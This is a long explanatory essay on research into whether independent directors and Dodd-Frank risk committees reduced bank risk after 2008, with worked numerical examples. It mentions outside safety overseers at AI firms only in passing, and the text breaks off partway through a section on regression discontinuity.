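# Independent directors and board risk committees at banks since 2008: the evidence, and what it predicts for outside safety overseers at AI firms

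## How a bank's board is meant to watch risk

A bank's shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets the broad course of the business and oversees its managers. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers and regulators relied on this arrangement to restrain risk-taking. They wanted directors from outside the company, a board committee devoted to risk, and a senior executive in charge of measuring it. AI companies have since brought outsiders into their own governance to oversee safety. Like outside directors at banks, who have long had the same problem, these overseers learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are meant to check.

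### Boards and independent directors

*Corporate governance of banks* (de Haan and Vlahu, 2013), a survey of the research, describes two main roles for a board. It monitors managers to check that they act in the shareholders' interest, and it advises them on large decisions. Shareholders need a monitor because managers know far more about the company than they do. In the United States and Britain, executives and outsiders sit together on one board. Most continental European countries separate them, with a supervisory board overseeing a management board.

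An independent director is a board member who is not an employee of the company and has no material business or family ties to it. New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and set specific limits on those ties. A director does not qualify as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years, or if a close relative was an executive officer there in that time. The same applies to anyone who received more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company within twelve months, apart from directors' fees, and to anyone who currently works for a firm whose yearly dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

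Owning shares in the bank, even a large number, does not by itself disqualify a director from being independent, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. An independent director may therefore gain a lot from a risky bet that pays off. The exchange's test also does not cover whether the director understands banking or has time for the job.

### Committees and the chief risk officer

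Boards divide their work among committees. The audit committee oversees the company's accounts, its compliance with the law, its outside auditor and its internal audit staff, who check the company's controls. The NYSE requires the committee to have at least three members, all independent and able to read financial statements. The committee must also discuss the company's policies on risk, although the exchange leaves managing risk to the chief executive and senior managers.

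A risk committee is a group of board members that oversees how a bank measures and controls risk but does not manage the risk itself. Large banks have a reason to separate this work from the audit, because accounts mostly record loans already made and losses already visible, while a bank that trades complicated contracts also needs estimates of what it could lose next year. No common rulebook governs those estimates the way accounting standards govern accounts, so someone on the board has to check that the estimates cover the large dangers and that every part of the bank calculates them the same way.

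The main international guidance is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which bank supervisors from the major economies wrote together. The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) summarises these principles as requiring a risk committee at any bank whose failure could damage the financial system and recommending one at other banks. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made risk committees compulsory for large banks.

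The chief risk officer (CRO) runs the bank's risk-management staff and is the risk committee's main source of information. This position is awkward because the CRO is a member of management who reports on management to the board. Under the Basel principles, the CRO should have direct access to the board, and the board or its risk committee should approve any appointment or dismissal of a CRO. Without these protections, a chief executive could replace a CRO for giving the committee unwelcome information.

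### Why lawmakers turned to boards after 2008

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, concluded in January 2011 that "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many important institutions were "a key cause". It rejected the argument, made by large financial firms before the crisis, that their instinct for survival would keep them from taking fatal risks. The chief executive of Citigroup had told the Commission that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms of the contracts that tied their company to the mortgage market. Directors who relied on these managers for information were unlikely to have known more.

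The finding rests on testimony from more than 700 witnesses and 19 days of public hearings, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Work of the Commission*. But only a majority of the commissioners supported it. The Commission's *Conclusions* list two dissents, which four commissioners wrote or joined. ThinkAdvisor (2011) reported that the split followed party lines, with Democrats stressing governance and Republicans putting more of the blame on the federal mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The majority also blamed regulators for not using their ample power. The Commission worked from cases and documents, and it did not show that banks with more independent directors, or with risk committees, had fared better in the crisis.

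The report did not prompt the law, since Congress had passed Dodd-Frank six months earlier. It is better evidence that many lawmakers at the time believed the banks' internal oversight had failed and that the law should therefore repair it.

### Five links between a director and a decision

For a board to restrain a bank, five things have to hold together.

1. The directors have a reason to care about the bank's risk.
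2. Some body on the board has the task of watching it.
3. That body receives accurate information while there is still time to act.
4. Its members are able to judge what they receive.
5. They have the power to change what management does, and the will to use it.

All five conditions must hold, because strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. An expert committee will reach the wrong answer if it has the wrong numbers, and a well-informed committee changes nothing if it never overrules anyone. A legislature can write the second condition into law in a sentence and approach the first by setting tests of independence, but the other three are much harder to legislate.

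Thomas Stanton, who had worked on the Commission's staff, made a similar point to the Federal Reserve while it was drafting the detailed rules under Dodd-Frank. Stanton (2012) had compared twelve financial firms, four that survived the crisis and eight that did not, and feared that banks would set up a committee and appoint a CRO only as a formality. Several firms had employed a CRO to little effect. At AIG, the unit taking the excessive risk denied the CRO access to information. Freddie Mac fired its CRO, and Lehman Brothers demoted its own. The broker MF Global later dismissed a CRO who had challenged the size of its bet on European government debt. Stanton already knew which firms had failed when he assessed how they made decisions, so he may have judged the survivors too favorably. Still, he proposed a useful test, in which examiners ask a bank for examples of the CRO's objection affecting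 the final decision.

### A loan portfolio, a limit and a breach

This example uses an invented bank to show how the chain should work. The terms come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries.

Suppose a bank has $20 billion in assets and $2 billion in owners' capital. It can lose $800 million before its capital falls below what regulators require, and this amount is its risk capacity. To stay well below that figure, the board decides that the bank should lose no more than $500 million in a severe recession. This is its risk appetite, the amount of risk a board says it will accept. Managers divide the $500 million among the lines of business, allowing $150 million for losses on office building loans. The risk staff estimate that these loans would lose 10% of their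 value in a severe recession, so the bank may hold at most $1.5 billion of them, which is its risk limit for such loans.

By June the office loans have grown to $1.65 billion, and the estimated recession loss is $165 million. That is only $15 million over the limit, so the breach looks minor on paper. The head of property lending still has to report it promptly to the CRO and senior management. The CRO must take it to the chief executive and the board if it is serious enough to threaten the bank's overall risk appetite.

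At the risk committee meeting, one director asks where the 10% came from. The chief risk officer explains that the estimate dates from when the offices were full, and that 15% would be more realistic with today's vacancies. That raises the estimated loss on the same loans to about $248 million. If every other line of business has used its full share, the bank stands to lose nearly $600 million, well beyond what the board agreed to.

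The committee has several reasonable choices. It can tell management to cut the office loans to $1 billion, which would bring the loss at 15% back to $150 million. It can keep the loans and have another line of business give up part of its share. It can also recommend that the full board accept more risk, since $600 million is still within capacity, provided that the directors do so openly and the loans earn enough to justify it. Afterwards, internal audit should check that staff reported the breach properly, and supervisors can read the minutes to see whether the board did more than approve what management proposed.

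The outcome would have been different if the head of lending, whose bonus depended on new loans, had held the June figure back until the autumn, or if nobody had asked about the 10%. In the second case, every number in the committee's papers would have been arithmetically correct, but the committee would still have misjudged the danger by more than $80 million.

### How researchers measure a bank's risk

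Outside researchers rarely see committee papers, so they look for signs of good or bad oversight in a bank's share price and loans, mostly using four measures.

Equity volatility is the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns, or the typical distance of a day's return from the average. A share that moves by +1%, −1%, +1% and −1% on four successive days has a volatility of 1%.

Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of a year's trading days, which is about 12 or 13 days. It can differ between banks with the same volatility. Suppose one share rises by 1% on ten days and falls by 1% on another ten. A second share does not move for 18 days, then gains 3.2% on one day and loses 3.2% on the next. Both have a volatility of about 1%, but on its worst day, which is 5% of the period, the second share fell about three times as much as the first.

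Nonperforming loans are loans on which the borrowers have stopped paying, usually for 90 days or more. If the invented bank has $200 million of them, they equal 1% of its assets. The measure is closely tied to the bank's lending, but it lags because a bank can make poor loans for years in a boom before the borrowers fall behind.

The Sharpe ratio measures a stock's return relative to its risk. It is the return above the risk-free rate (roughly what a safe government bond pays), divided by the standard deviation of the return. If a bank's shares return 10% in a year when the risk-free rate is 2%, and the standard deviation of the return is 20%, the ratio is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4.

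### Why better oversight need not mean less risk

Suppose this bank's new risk committee finds a trading desk that loses money on most of its bets and closes it. The directors now trust the bank's figures more and let it expand a risky but profitable kind of lending. The return rises to 17% and its standard deviation, or volatility, rises to 25%, but the Sharpe ratio improves from 0.4 to 0.6. A researcher who looked only at volatility would conclude that the committee had failed.

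In *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks* (2016), the economist René Stulz separates good risks, which are worth taking on their own terms, from bad ones, which offer only danger. In his example of a bad risk, a trader sells insurance against a market collapse for less than it is worth. The trader's bonus grows as long as the market holds up. If it collapses, the bank bears the loss, and the trader would have had no bonus anyway. A good committee wants the bank to avoid bad risks and take good ones up to the point where the danger of financial distress costs more than they earn.

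The level of risk that is best for a bank's shareholders is seldom the lowest available. Stulz imagines a bank that is worth most to its shareholders with a credit rating of A. Borrowers with that rating defaulted at an average rate of 0.08% a year between 1981 and 2011. To earn AAA, the top rating, the bank would have to turn away too much profitable business. Stulz (2022), in *Risk‐Taking and Risk Management by Banks*, restated the conclusion that the job is to keep a bank's risk in line with its appetite, not to minimise that risk.

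Lawmakers wanted risk committees to reduce risk because much of the damage from a large bank's failure falls on other banks, taxpayers and people who never owned its shares. Stulz accepts that the amount of risk that suits shareholders can be too much for society. A risk committee could therefore do everything its shareholders want and still disappoint the legislators who required it. If a study finds no fall in risk, that is stronger evidence that the committees fell short of legislators' hopes than that they did their job badly.

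### The selection problem

Even with the right measure, a simple comparison of banks can mislead. Suppose ten banks have a risk committee, ten don't, and the committees have no effect. In a crisis, every large bank loses 8% of its assets and every small one loses 3%. Eight of the ten banks with committees are large, compared with two of the ten without, because large banks are more complicated and so more likely to want a committee. The banks with committees then lose 7% on average and the others 4%, so the committees appear to increase losses.

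Banks that choose a governance arrangement differ from other banks in other ways, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the arrangement's effect. This selection problem is easy to fix here, because the gap disappears when researchers compare banks of similar size. Other differences are harder to observe. A cautious chief executive may both welcome a strong chief risk officer and avoid bad loans, and researchers would then credit the risk officer with the effects of the chief executive's caution. Dodd-Frank partly addresses this problem because it required committees at banks that had not chosen to have them.

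## Independence: whose interests the directors served in 2008

Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. An independent director who fulfils those duties will restrain a bank only as far as that suits its shareholders, who can gain from risks that leave everyone else worse off. Whether independent boards made banks safer in 2008 therefore depends partly on how strong this conflict between shareholders and everyone else is.

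### Who gains when a bank takes a risk

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100 and owes 92 to depositors, whose money a public insurer guarantees. The shareholders own whatever remains after the bank repays its depositors. The directors must choose between two plans. After a year, the assets will be worth 102 for certain under the safe plan, and either 120 or 80, with equal chance, under the risky plan.

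| | Assets | Shareholders receive | Depositors or their insurer lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky plan, good result | 120 | 28 | 0 |
| Risky plan, bad result | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| Risky plan, average | 100 | 14 | 6 |

The risky plan is worse overall, because the assets will be worth 100 on average instead of 102. But the shareholders cannot lose more than their stake, so the plan raises their expected payoff from 10 to 14. The insurer bears an expected cost of 6, of which 4 goes to the shareholders and 2 is lost. A director who thinks only of the shareholders should vote for the risky plan.

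The conflict arises because shareholders supply so little of the bank's money. If deposits were 80 instead of 92, the shareholders would receive 22 from the safe plan and an average of 20 from the risky one, so the same director would vote for the safe plan. In this example, shareholders prefer the risky plan only when deposits exceed 84.

Real banks' leverage is close to the dangerous end of the range. De Haan and Vlahu give 10 as a typical bank's leverage ratio, far above that of most other companies, and the invented bank's assets are 12.5 times its capital. Ordinary lenders would charge a borrower more for taking such risks. Insured depositors have little reason to, so the bank can take them and still borrow cheaply. The insurer's loss also excludes the wider damage a bank failure causes. De Haan and Vlahu cite an estimate that governments spent an average of 13% of a year's national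 output resolving each of 147 banking crises since the 1970s.

### What independence from managers changes

Managers often have reasons to want less risk than shareholders do. An investor can spread money over many companies, but a chief executive has one job and may hold much of their savings in the same company's shares. De Haan and Vlahu conclude that a board seeking to maximise shareholders' wealth would encourage managers to take more risk, which also raises the chance of failure. By this argument, a board that is more independent of cautious managers could make a bank riskier. But large bonuses can make managers want more risk than shareholders do, and then an independent board might restrain them.

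Independent directors also have reputations to protect. Many hope to join other boards, and studies of ordinary companies find that directors whose companies do badly get fewer board seats afterwards. This gives them a reason to fear a collapse that a shareholder with fifty investments does not have. But Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey point out in *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change* that the effect on directors' behaviour depends on what the people who choose them count as good performance. Research on ordinary companies usually takes that to mean serving shareholders. After the crisis, the Basel Committee told bank boards to consider depositors' interests as well, and supervisors in many countries can refuse or remove directors they judge unfit. Directors who wanted a long career in banking therefore had more reason to be careful.

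The theory therefore allows independence to push risk in either direction.

### Share prices and boards in the crisis

Large banks in the same country fared very differently. By January 2008 Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), while JPMorgan Chase had lost $1.3 billion. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) examined whether the firms' boards and owners could explain such differences.

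The study covered 296 financial firms from 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 177 were banks, and the rest were insurers and brokerages. For each firm, the researchers calculated the percentage of directors in December 2006 who were not full-time employees. This test of independence is looser than the New York Stock Exchange's, since a recently retired executive or the owner of a major supplier would pass it. The researchers also calculated the return from buying the firm's shares at the start of 2007 and holding them until the end of September 2008, just before the largest government rescues.

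The average firm's shares lost 29%, and firms with a higher proportion of independent directors did worse. After the researchers adjusted for size, debt, industry, country and the previous year's return, a proportion 10 percentage points higher was associated with a return about 4 points lower. On a board of 12, replacing one executive with an independent director would correspond to a return about 3 points lower. That is small compared with the differences between firms, and all the factors in the model together accounted for only about a fifth of those differences.

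Firms with more independent boards also reported larger writedowns (reductions in the stated value of assets). The size of the writedowns does not show whether these firms held worse assets or had directors who insisted on admitting losses sooner.

If independent directors had pushed managers to take more risks for shareholders, their firms should have been riskier before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues measured risk by the volatility of each firm's shares from 2004 to 2006 and by a Moody's estimate of its chance of defaulting within a year. They found no reliable link between either measure and board independence. Both measures were higher at firms where institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, owned more of the shares, and those firms also did worse in the crisis. The evidence therefore fits the shareholder-incentive argument for firms with more institutional ownership,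 but not for firms with more independent boards.

This is less reassuring about the directors than it looks. In December 2006, Moody's estimated that the median firm in the sample had about a 0.04% chance of default. Its estimates relied heavily on share prices, and investors had not yet recognised the danger in mortgage securities, so the estimates were unlikely to pick out the firms that held the most of these securities. Independent boards could have approved large risks that did not show up in these figures.

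### Selling shares at the worst moment

Erkens and colleagues prefer another explanation for the poor returns. They argue that independent directors pressed managers to raise new capital during the crisis, which made the firms safer but cost existing shareholders money.

The invented bank shows how this can happen. Suppose it has chosen the risky plan, and nobody yet knows whether its assets will end the year at 120 or 80. The existing shares are worth 14, the average of 28 and nothing. The board now sells new shares for 12 and keeps the cash. The bank will end the year with either 132 or 92, so it can repay the 92 it owes depositors in both cases. All the shares together are worth 20, the average of 40 and nothing. The new investors will pay 12 only if their shares are worth that much, which leaves 8 for the original shareholders. The original shareholders have lost 6 of their 14, or 43%,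 and the insurer's expected loss has fallen from 6 to zero.

A bank's share price can fall when the bank acts more safely. This can explain why managers and owners put off raising capital when a bank most needs it. A director who votes to sell new shares helps depositors and taxpayers at the expense of the shareholders who elected the board.

In the sample, 57 firms sold new shares during the crisis, raising an average of 2% of their assets. Erkens and colleagues found that over the three days around each announcement, the firms' shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the world market. The price of insurance against default on their debt also fell, by about 0.04 percentage points of the amount insured. That change is small, but as in the example, shareholders lost while creditors became safer. If the announcements had only revealed bad news about the firms, the price of default insurance should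 have risen.

Firms with more independent boards raised more capital, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of each firm's writedowns. When the researchers repeated the main comparison without the 57 firms, the gap in returns linked to a 10-point difference in board independence shrank from about 4 percentage points to about 1, which they could not distinguish from zero.

That last test is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Firms that sold shares in a falling market were often in trouble. If firms with independent boards had worse assets, removing the firms that needed capital would also shrink the gap. The estimate for the remaining 239 firms has a margin of error wide enough to include the original 4 points.

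There is some evidence that raising capital helped firms survive. Erkens and colleagues paired each firm that sold shares with one that had not and whose shares had performed similarly beforehand. During the crisis, 2% of the firms that raised capital left the stock exchange, compared with 11% of the others. With 57 pairs, that is a difference of about five firms. Leaving the exchange is also an imperfect sign of failure, since a healthy firm leaves when another company buys it. The researchers found no difference in the two groups' later returns through 2009, possibly because government rescues supported firms that had not raised capital.

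Because the researchers measured boards in 2006, the link between outside directors and lower returns can't be the result of firms changing their boards in response to the crisis. But selection could still explain it, since complicated firms may have both wanted more outside directors and owned more of the securities that later collapsed. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for board size, whether the firm had a risk committee, directors' financial expertise and whether the chief executive also chaired the board, though it weakened somewhat when they included most of these factors at once. They had no record of who proposed the share sales, so regulators or executives may have pushed for some of them.

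Still, earlier research makes the result plausible. Studies of ordinary companies had mostly found no link between independence and performance, and the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach suggested that independence might matter mainly for rare decisions or in a crisis. Selling shares to save a bank is such a decision. The board can see the problem and votes on the response, whereas mortgage risk may build up slowly without the board ever voting on it.

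### Other samples and a contrary finding

Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz studied large banks around the world in the same period. They found in a 2010 working paper, as Erkens and colleagues report, that banks whose boards scored higher on an index of shareholder-friendly governance had worse returns in the crisis. This fits the idea that serving shareholders well before 2007 did not protect a bank. But the index combined many features of governance, and Beltratti and Stulz did not identify which one explained the result. The selection problem also applies, since banks choose most of those features themselves.

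Fernandes, Farinha and colleagues found a similar result for independence itself among European banks. Their paper, *Supervisory Boards, Financial Crisis and Bank Performance*, examined 72 listed banks from 17 countries, which classified an average of 41% of their directors as independent. The banks' shares lost an average of 64.5% between July 2007 and December 2008. Losses were larger at banks with more independent boards and smaller at banks whose outside directors had longer banking experience.

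The direction of this finding is more believable than its size. The fullest version of the model uses only 54 banks to estimate the effects of 17 measures, along with separate adjustments for each country. If its result is in percentage points, it implies that shares in a bank with 95% independent directors would return 168 points less than shares in a bank with none, although no share can lose more than 100%. The sample also leaves out every bank whose shares stopped trading during the crisis. If independent directors helped weak banks survive by having them sell new shares, those banks would stay in the sample and lower the average return for independent boards, while weak banks with fewer independent directors would drop out.

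Fernandes and colleagues also built an index that gave banks a point for each recommended board feature, including above-average independence. Banks with higher scores did better, even though independence on its own was associated with worse returns, so other board features must have outweighed it. A bank's overall governance score can therefore be a poor measure of what its independent directors contributed.

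*Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch*, by Yeh, Chung and Liu, looked at committees instead of whole boards and reached a more favourable conclusion. They collected data on the 20 largest financial institutions in each of eight countries, leaving 338 yearly observations from 2005 to 2008 after they removed incomplete cases. In 2007 and 2008, institutions with more independent audit and risk committees had higher stock returns and profits. Ten points more independence on the audit committee was associated with a yearly stock return about 2 percentage points higher. For the risk committee, the difference was about 0.7 points. They found no such benefit from independent pay or nominating committees.

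Their explanation is that independent members can question risks without pressure from managers. This need not conflict with the findings on whole boards, because a bank with many executives on its board can still have an audit committee of outsiders.

However, these committees hardly differed in independence. On average, 97% of audit committee members and 90% of risk committee members were already independent. France was the exception, with about half on each, while no other country's audit committees averaged below 92%. French institutions also had the worst stock returns of the eight countries in 2007 and 2008, losing an average of 34% a year. The main model compares institutions in different countries without adjusting for country, so some of the apparent benefit of independence may reflect differences between France and the other countries. Yeh and colleagues found that the link was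 stronger in civil-law countries, which include France. Erkens and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing firms within countries.

### Bailouts and the years that followed

Share prices are a poor guide to whether a bank endangered other people's money. A government rescue is a more direct sign, since taxpayers had to provide capital that the bank had lost or could not raise elsewhere.

De Haan and Vlahu report that the economist Renée Adams compared American financial firms with other companies from 1996 to 2007 on eight features of governance, including board independence, attendance at meetings and pay. The financial firms looked worse on some and better on others, so by the usual standards their boards were not obviously weaker before the crisis. According to Fernandes and colleagues, she also found that banks that received bailout money had more independent boards than those that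 did not.

Adams suggested that outsiders were less likely to know how a bank worked internally or to understand how it packaged loans into securities. If so, independent directors may have failed to stop dangerous risks because they could not recognize them, regardless of what they thought they owed shareholders. A simple comparison of rescued and unrescued banks cannot test this, because governments chose which banks to rescue.

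Vallascas and colleagues made the comparison with more adjustments, including for each bank's size, lending and capital. They studied the boards of 262 large banks from 45 countries at the end of 2006. Of these banks, 54 received government capital between 2007 and 2009. Banks with more independent boards received more public money relative to their assets, and this was also true when American banks were analyzed separately. In the model with the most adjustments, the odds of a rescue were also about 50% higher when the share of independent directors was 10 percentage points higher. In a simpler model, the link with the odds was too weak to distinguish from chance.

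These results have several possible explanations. Independent directors may have allowed larger risks, either for the shareholders' sake or through ignorance. They may also have been more willing to accept government capital, just as independent boards seem to have been more willing to sell shares. A board that refused help and hoped for a recovery would count as a success in this comparison if the bank survived. Still, the results are evidence against the hope that independent directors would spare taxpayers the cost of a rescue.

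Vallascas and colleagues then followed the banks' risk from 2005 to 2014. They used equity volatility, two measures of losses on the worst trading days, and the Z-score, which compares a bank's capital and profits with how much its profits vary. A bank with a higher Z-score can absorb a larger shock before its capital runs out. They asked whether the same bank was safer in years after it had a more independent board. Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture.

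Up to 2009, they found no link between independence and any of the four measures. Afterwards, more independence went with less risk, but the change was small. Ten more points of independence went with a further reduction of roughly 2% in volatility and in the average loss on the worst days.

Even this improvement came from the rescued banks. At banks that had not needed rescue, independence had no more effect on these measures after 2009 than before. It was associated with a larger increase in capital at those banks, which is some sign of caution, but the increase was not enough to change their overall measured risk.

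The researchers suggest that directors of rescued banks became stricter because regulators and the press were watching them closely. Alternatively, the authorities may have demanded both new directors and less risk, in which case the directors may have added little. Comparing a bank with its own past does not separate these explanations, because the pressure arrived at the same time as the change. The researchers tried several statistical remedies, including one that used newspaper circulation to predict how independent boards would be. Most of the results held, but the researchers did not claim that independence caused the fall in risk. Under either explanation, independent boards were associated with lower risk mainly at banks where a government had already put in money and had its own reasons to demand restraint.

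## The risk committee required by Dodd-Frank and the tests of its effect

Congress had little evidence that risk committees made banks safer when it made them compulsory in 2010. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, know of no study or economic theory from before the law showing that compulsory committees would help shareholders or the financial system. But the law gave researchers a group of banks that changed their boards because they had to, which the studies of independent directors lacked.

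### What the law and the Federal Reserve's rule require

Section 165(h) of Dodd-Frank originally required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and it left the details to the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises bank holding companies. The Fed finished its rule in March 2014. Banks with $50 billion or more on June 30, 2014 had to comply by January 1, 2015, and those with $10 billion to $50 billion had until July 1, 2015.

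The law's text, in the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, is brief. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) and *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, by the law professor David Wishnick, describe what the Fed added to it.

| | Section 165(h) | The Fed's rule |
|---|---|---|
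| Task | Oversee risk management across the whole company | Approve and regularly review the bank's risk policies, and receive the CRO's reports |
| Independence | As many independent directors as the Fed thinks appropriate | An independent chair |
| Expertise | At least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm | That experience must come from a financial firm |
| Meetings | No requirement | At least once a quarter |
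| CRO | No requirement | Banks with $50 billion or more must have one, who reports to both the chief executive and the committee |

The committee also needs a written charter, approved by the board, that sets out its job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), risk-management policy must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", so a bank's audit committee cannot also serve as its risk committee.

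Outsiders can easily check some of these requirements, such as the independent chair and the quarterly meetings, but expertise is harder. Balasubramanyan and colleagues read the biographies that banks publish and could not objectively judge whether a committee had a real expert, or whether its other members understood risk management. They had to leave both questions out of their definition of a compliant committee.

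In May 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold for a required risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the Fed revised its rule the following year. The invented bank, with $20 billion in assets, would have needed a committee in 2015 but could have dissolved it after the change. The $50 billion threshold was still in the U.S. Code in January 2026. The Fed may also require a committee at a smaller publicly traded bank if it thinks the bank needs one.

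Boards of the largest banks also face less formal expectations, which the Fed set out in its 2021 guidance on board effectiveness. According to O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Regulation 2025*, the Fed expects the board of a holding company with at least $100 billion in assets to set a clear direction for strategy and risk appetite, manage its own information needs and hold managers accountable. A board that manages its own information needs decides what managers must report, instead of accepting whatever they choose to send.

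The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, including many that belong to these holding companies. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the OCC's standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets call for two or more independent directors, but the chair need not be one of them. In August 2026, the OCC guidelines still set minimum standards for boards on independent judgment, training and self-assessment. In the June 2026 eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the Fed's rules for companies that own savings institutions still required a separate risk committee with its own charter.

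### Whose safety the committee serves

A committee that serves shareholders may accept more risk than the public would want. So if risk does not fall, whether the law has failed depends on what Congress was trying to achieve.

Wishnick traces the risk committee requirement to two competing bills. Senators Charles Schumer and Maria Cantwell proposed risk committees for public companies in every industry, under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that protects investors. Senator Christopher Dodd proposed them only for large financial firms, alongside other measures to keep the financial system stable. The final law mostly followed Dodd's version.

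Stulz and colleagues instead argue that Congress saw a missing committee mainly as a failure of corporate governance, which harmed shareholders and so led to too much risk. They infer this from the fact that the mandate covers only publicly traded banks. But the choice between the two bills is more direct evidence of Congress's intent, so it's fair to judge the law by whether banks became safer for the public.

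The Fed wrote little of that purpose into its rule. Wishnick notes that the rule mostly describes procedures, such as reviewing policies and keeping records. It connects the board's work to the bank's safety only for liquidity risk, the danger that a bank runs short of cash to meet its obligations, and that part applies only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Like the NYSE's test, the rule requires independence from managers but not from shareholders' appetite for risk.

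Some banks have gone further on their own. Wishnick read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banks under the Fed's supervision as of September 2024. JPMorgan Chase's charter requires the committee to try to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks. Ten of the 16 charters do not mention safety, soundness or financial stability.

Risk committee members' pay does not encourage caution either. In 2023, every JPMorgan director received $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in stock. Members of the risk committee received another $15,000 and its chair $25,000. At all the banks Wishnick studied, risk committee members received the same basic mix of cash and stock as the other directors, so they had the same reasons to care about the share price.

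### Comparing changes in risk

Banks became much less volatile after 2010, whether or not they had just set up a risk committee, because the financial crisis was over. Researchers use difference-in-differences to separate the committee's effect from the recovery. They compare the change over time in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group.

In an invented example, ten banks had no risk committee in 2010, and the law required them to create one. Ten other banks already had one. The table gives the average daily volatility of the banks' shares.

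| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks forced to add a committee | 3.0% | 1.8% | −1.2 points |
| Banks that already had one | 3.4% | 2.2% | −1.2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the committees' effect is zero. A researcher who looked only at the banks in the first row would wrongly credit the committees with a fall of 1.2 points, because the other group fell by the same amount. One who compared the two groups only after the law would wrongly credit the committees with a 0.4-point gap that existed before it.

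The method works only if risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups had no bank needed to add a committee. For example, if the new committees lowered volatility by 0.3 points, but other new rules lowered it by an extra 0.3 points at the banks that already had committees, the estimate would still be zero.

### Banks that had to add a committee

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used this method to test the mandate in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024). They describe the design in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*. Their data cover 2005 to 2018 and include banks that had more than $3 billion in assets in at least one of those years.

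Many banks above the legal threshold already had a risk committee, so the treated group (the banks counted as affected) contained only those that were subject to the requirement but did not yet meet it when the president signed the law. The comparison group contained banks that were subject to the requirement and already met it. Both groups had to follow the rest of Dodd-Frank, which helps separate the effect of the committee requirement from the effects of the law's other parts.

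Banks had almost five years to comply, so the researchers left out each bank's transition years. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, for example, they compared risk up to 2010 with risk from 2013 onward.

They measured risk in five ways: volatility, tail risk, estimated chance of default, use of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) and nonperforming loans. They tested the CRO requirement as well as the committee, and added a method comparing banks on either side of the legal threshold. In all, they ran 120 versions of the test. Risk fell by a statistically significant amount in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and showed no significant change in 83%.

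That is about four falls, 17 rises and 99 tests with no clear result. If neither requirement had any effect, tests with the usual 5% error rate would still produce about three significant falls and three significant rises, so chance alone could explain the number of falls.

The rises are more common, but they are poor evidence that oversight makes banks riskier. The tests reuse the same banks, so a few unusual ones can affect many results. In the 2019 version of the study, the significant rises came from the tests of chief risk officers, and only four banks had been forced to appoint one. The rise in volatility disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

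The 2019 version, whose data end in 2015, covers 52 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets both when the law passed and when the Fed measured their size in 2014. Of these, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 had to add one. Average daily volatility fell from 2.9% to 1.6% at the 38 banks and from 2.6% to 1.7% at the 14. The drop was 0.4 percentage points smaller at the banks that had to add a committee, but the researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance.

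Even this small gap probably reflects the crisis more than the committees. Volatility had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall. Excluding 2008 and 2009 and adjusting for other differences between the banks brought the estimated effect of adding a committee to almost exactly zero.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also reported strong evidence in 2019 that risk fell after the law in general. With their adjustments, volatility was about 1.1 points lower after 2010. Most of that reflects the end of the crisis, because the fall shrinks to about 0.2 points when they exclude 2008 and 2009. The remaining 0.2 points could come from any of the changes after 2010, including better economic conditions.

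One result favoured the committees. When the researchers counted only committees that met the rules they could check, Moody's estimates of the chance of default fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at the banks that had to add a committee. That is a large change relative to a typical bank's 0.4% chance of default. The researchers say the result disappears when they exclude the crisis years, but their table for that test still shows falls of a little over 0.2 points.

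Even so, this result depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw averages for the same group of committees, the chance of default fell slightly less at the forced banks (about 0.10 points) than at the others (about 0.15 points). The researchers also found no fall when they compared banks around the $10 billion threshold. The result is weak evidence for the mandate, though it means the measures did not all agree.

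### Banks just above and below $10 billion

That comparison uses a method called regression discontinuity, which looks at firms just above and just below a legal threshold. A bank with $10.1 billion in assets is much like a bank with $9.9 billion, but in 2015 only the larger one had to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at $10 billion.

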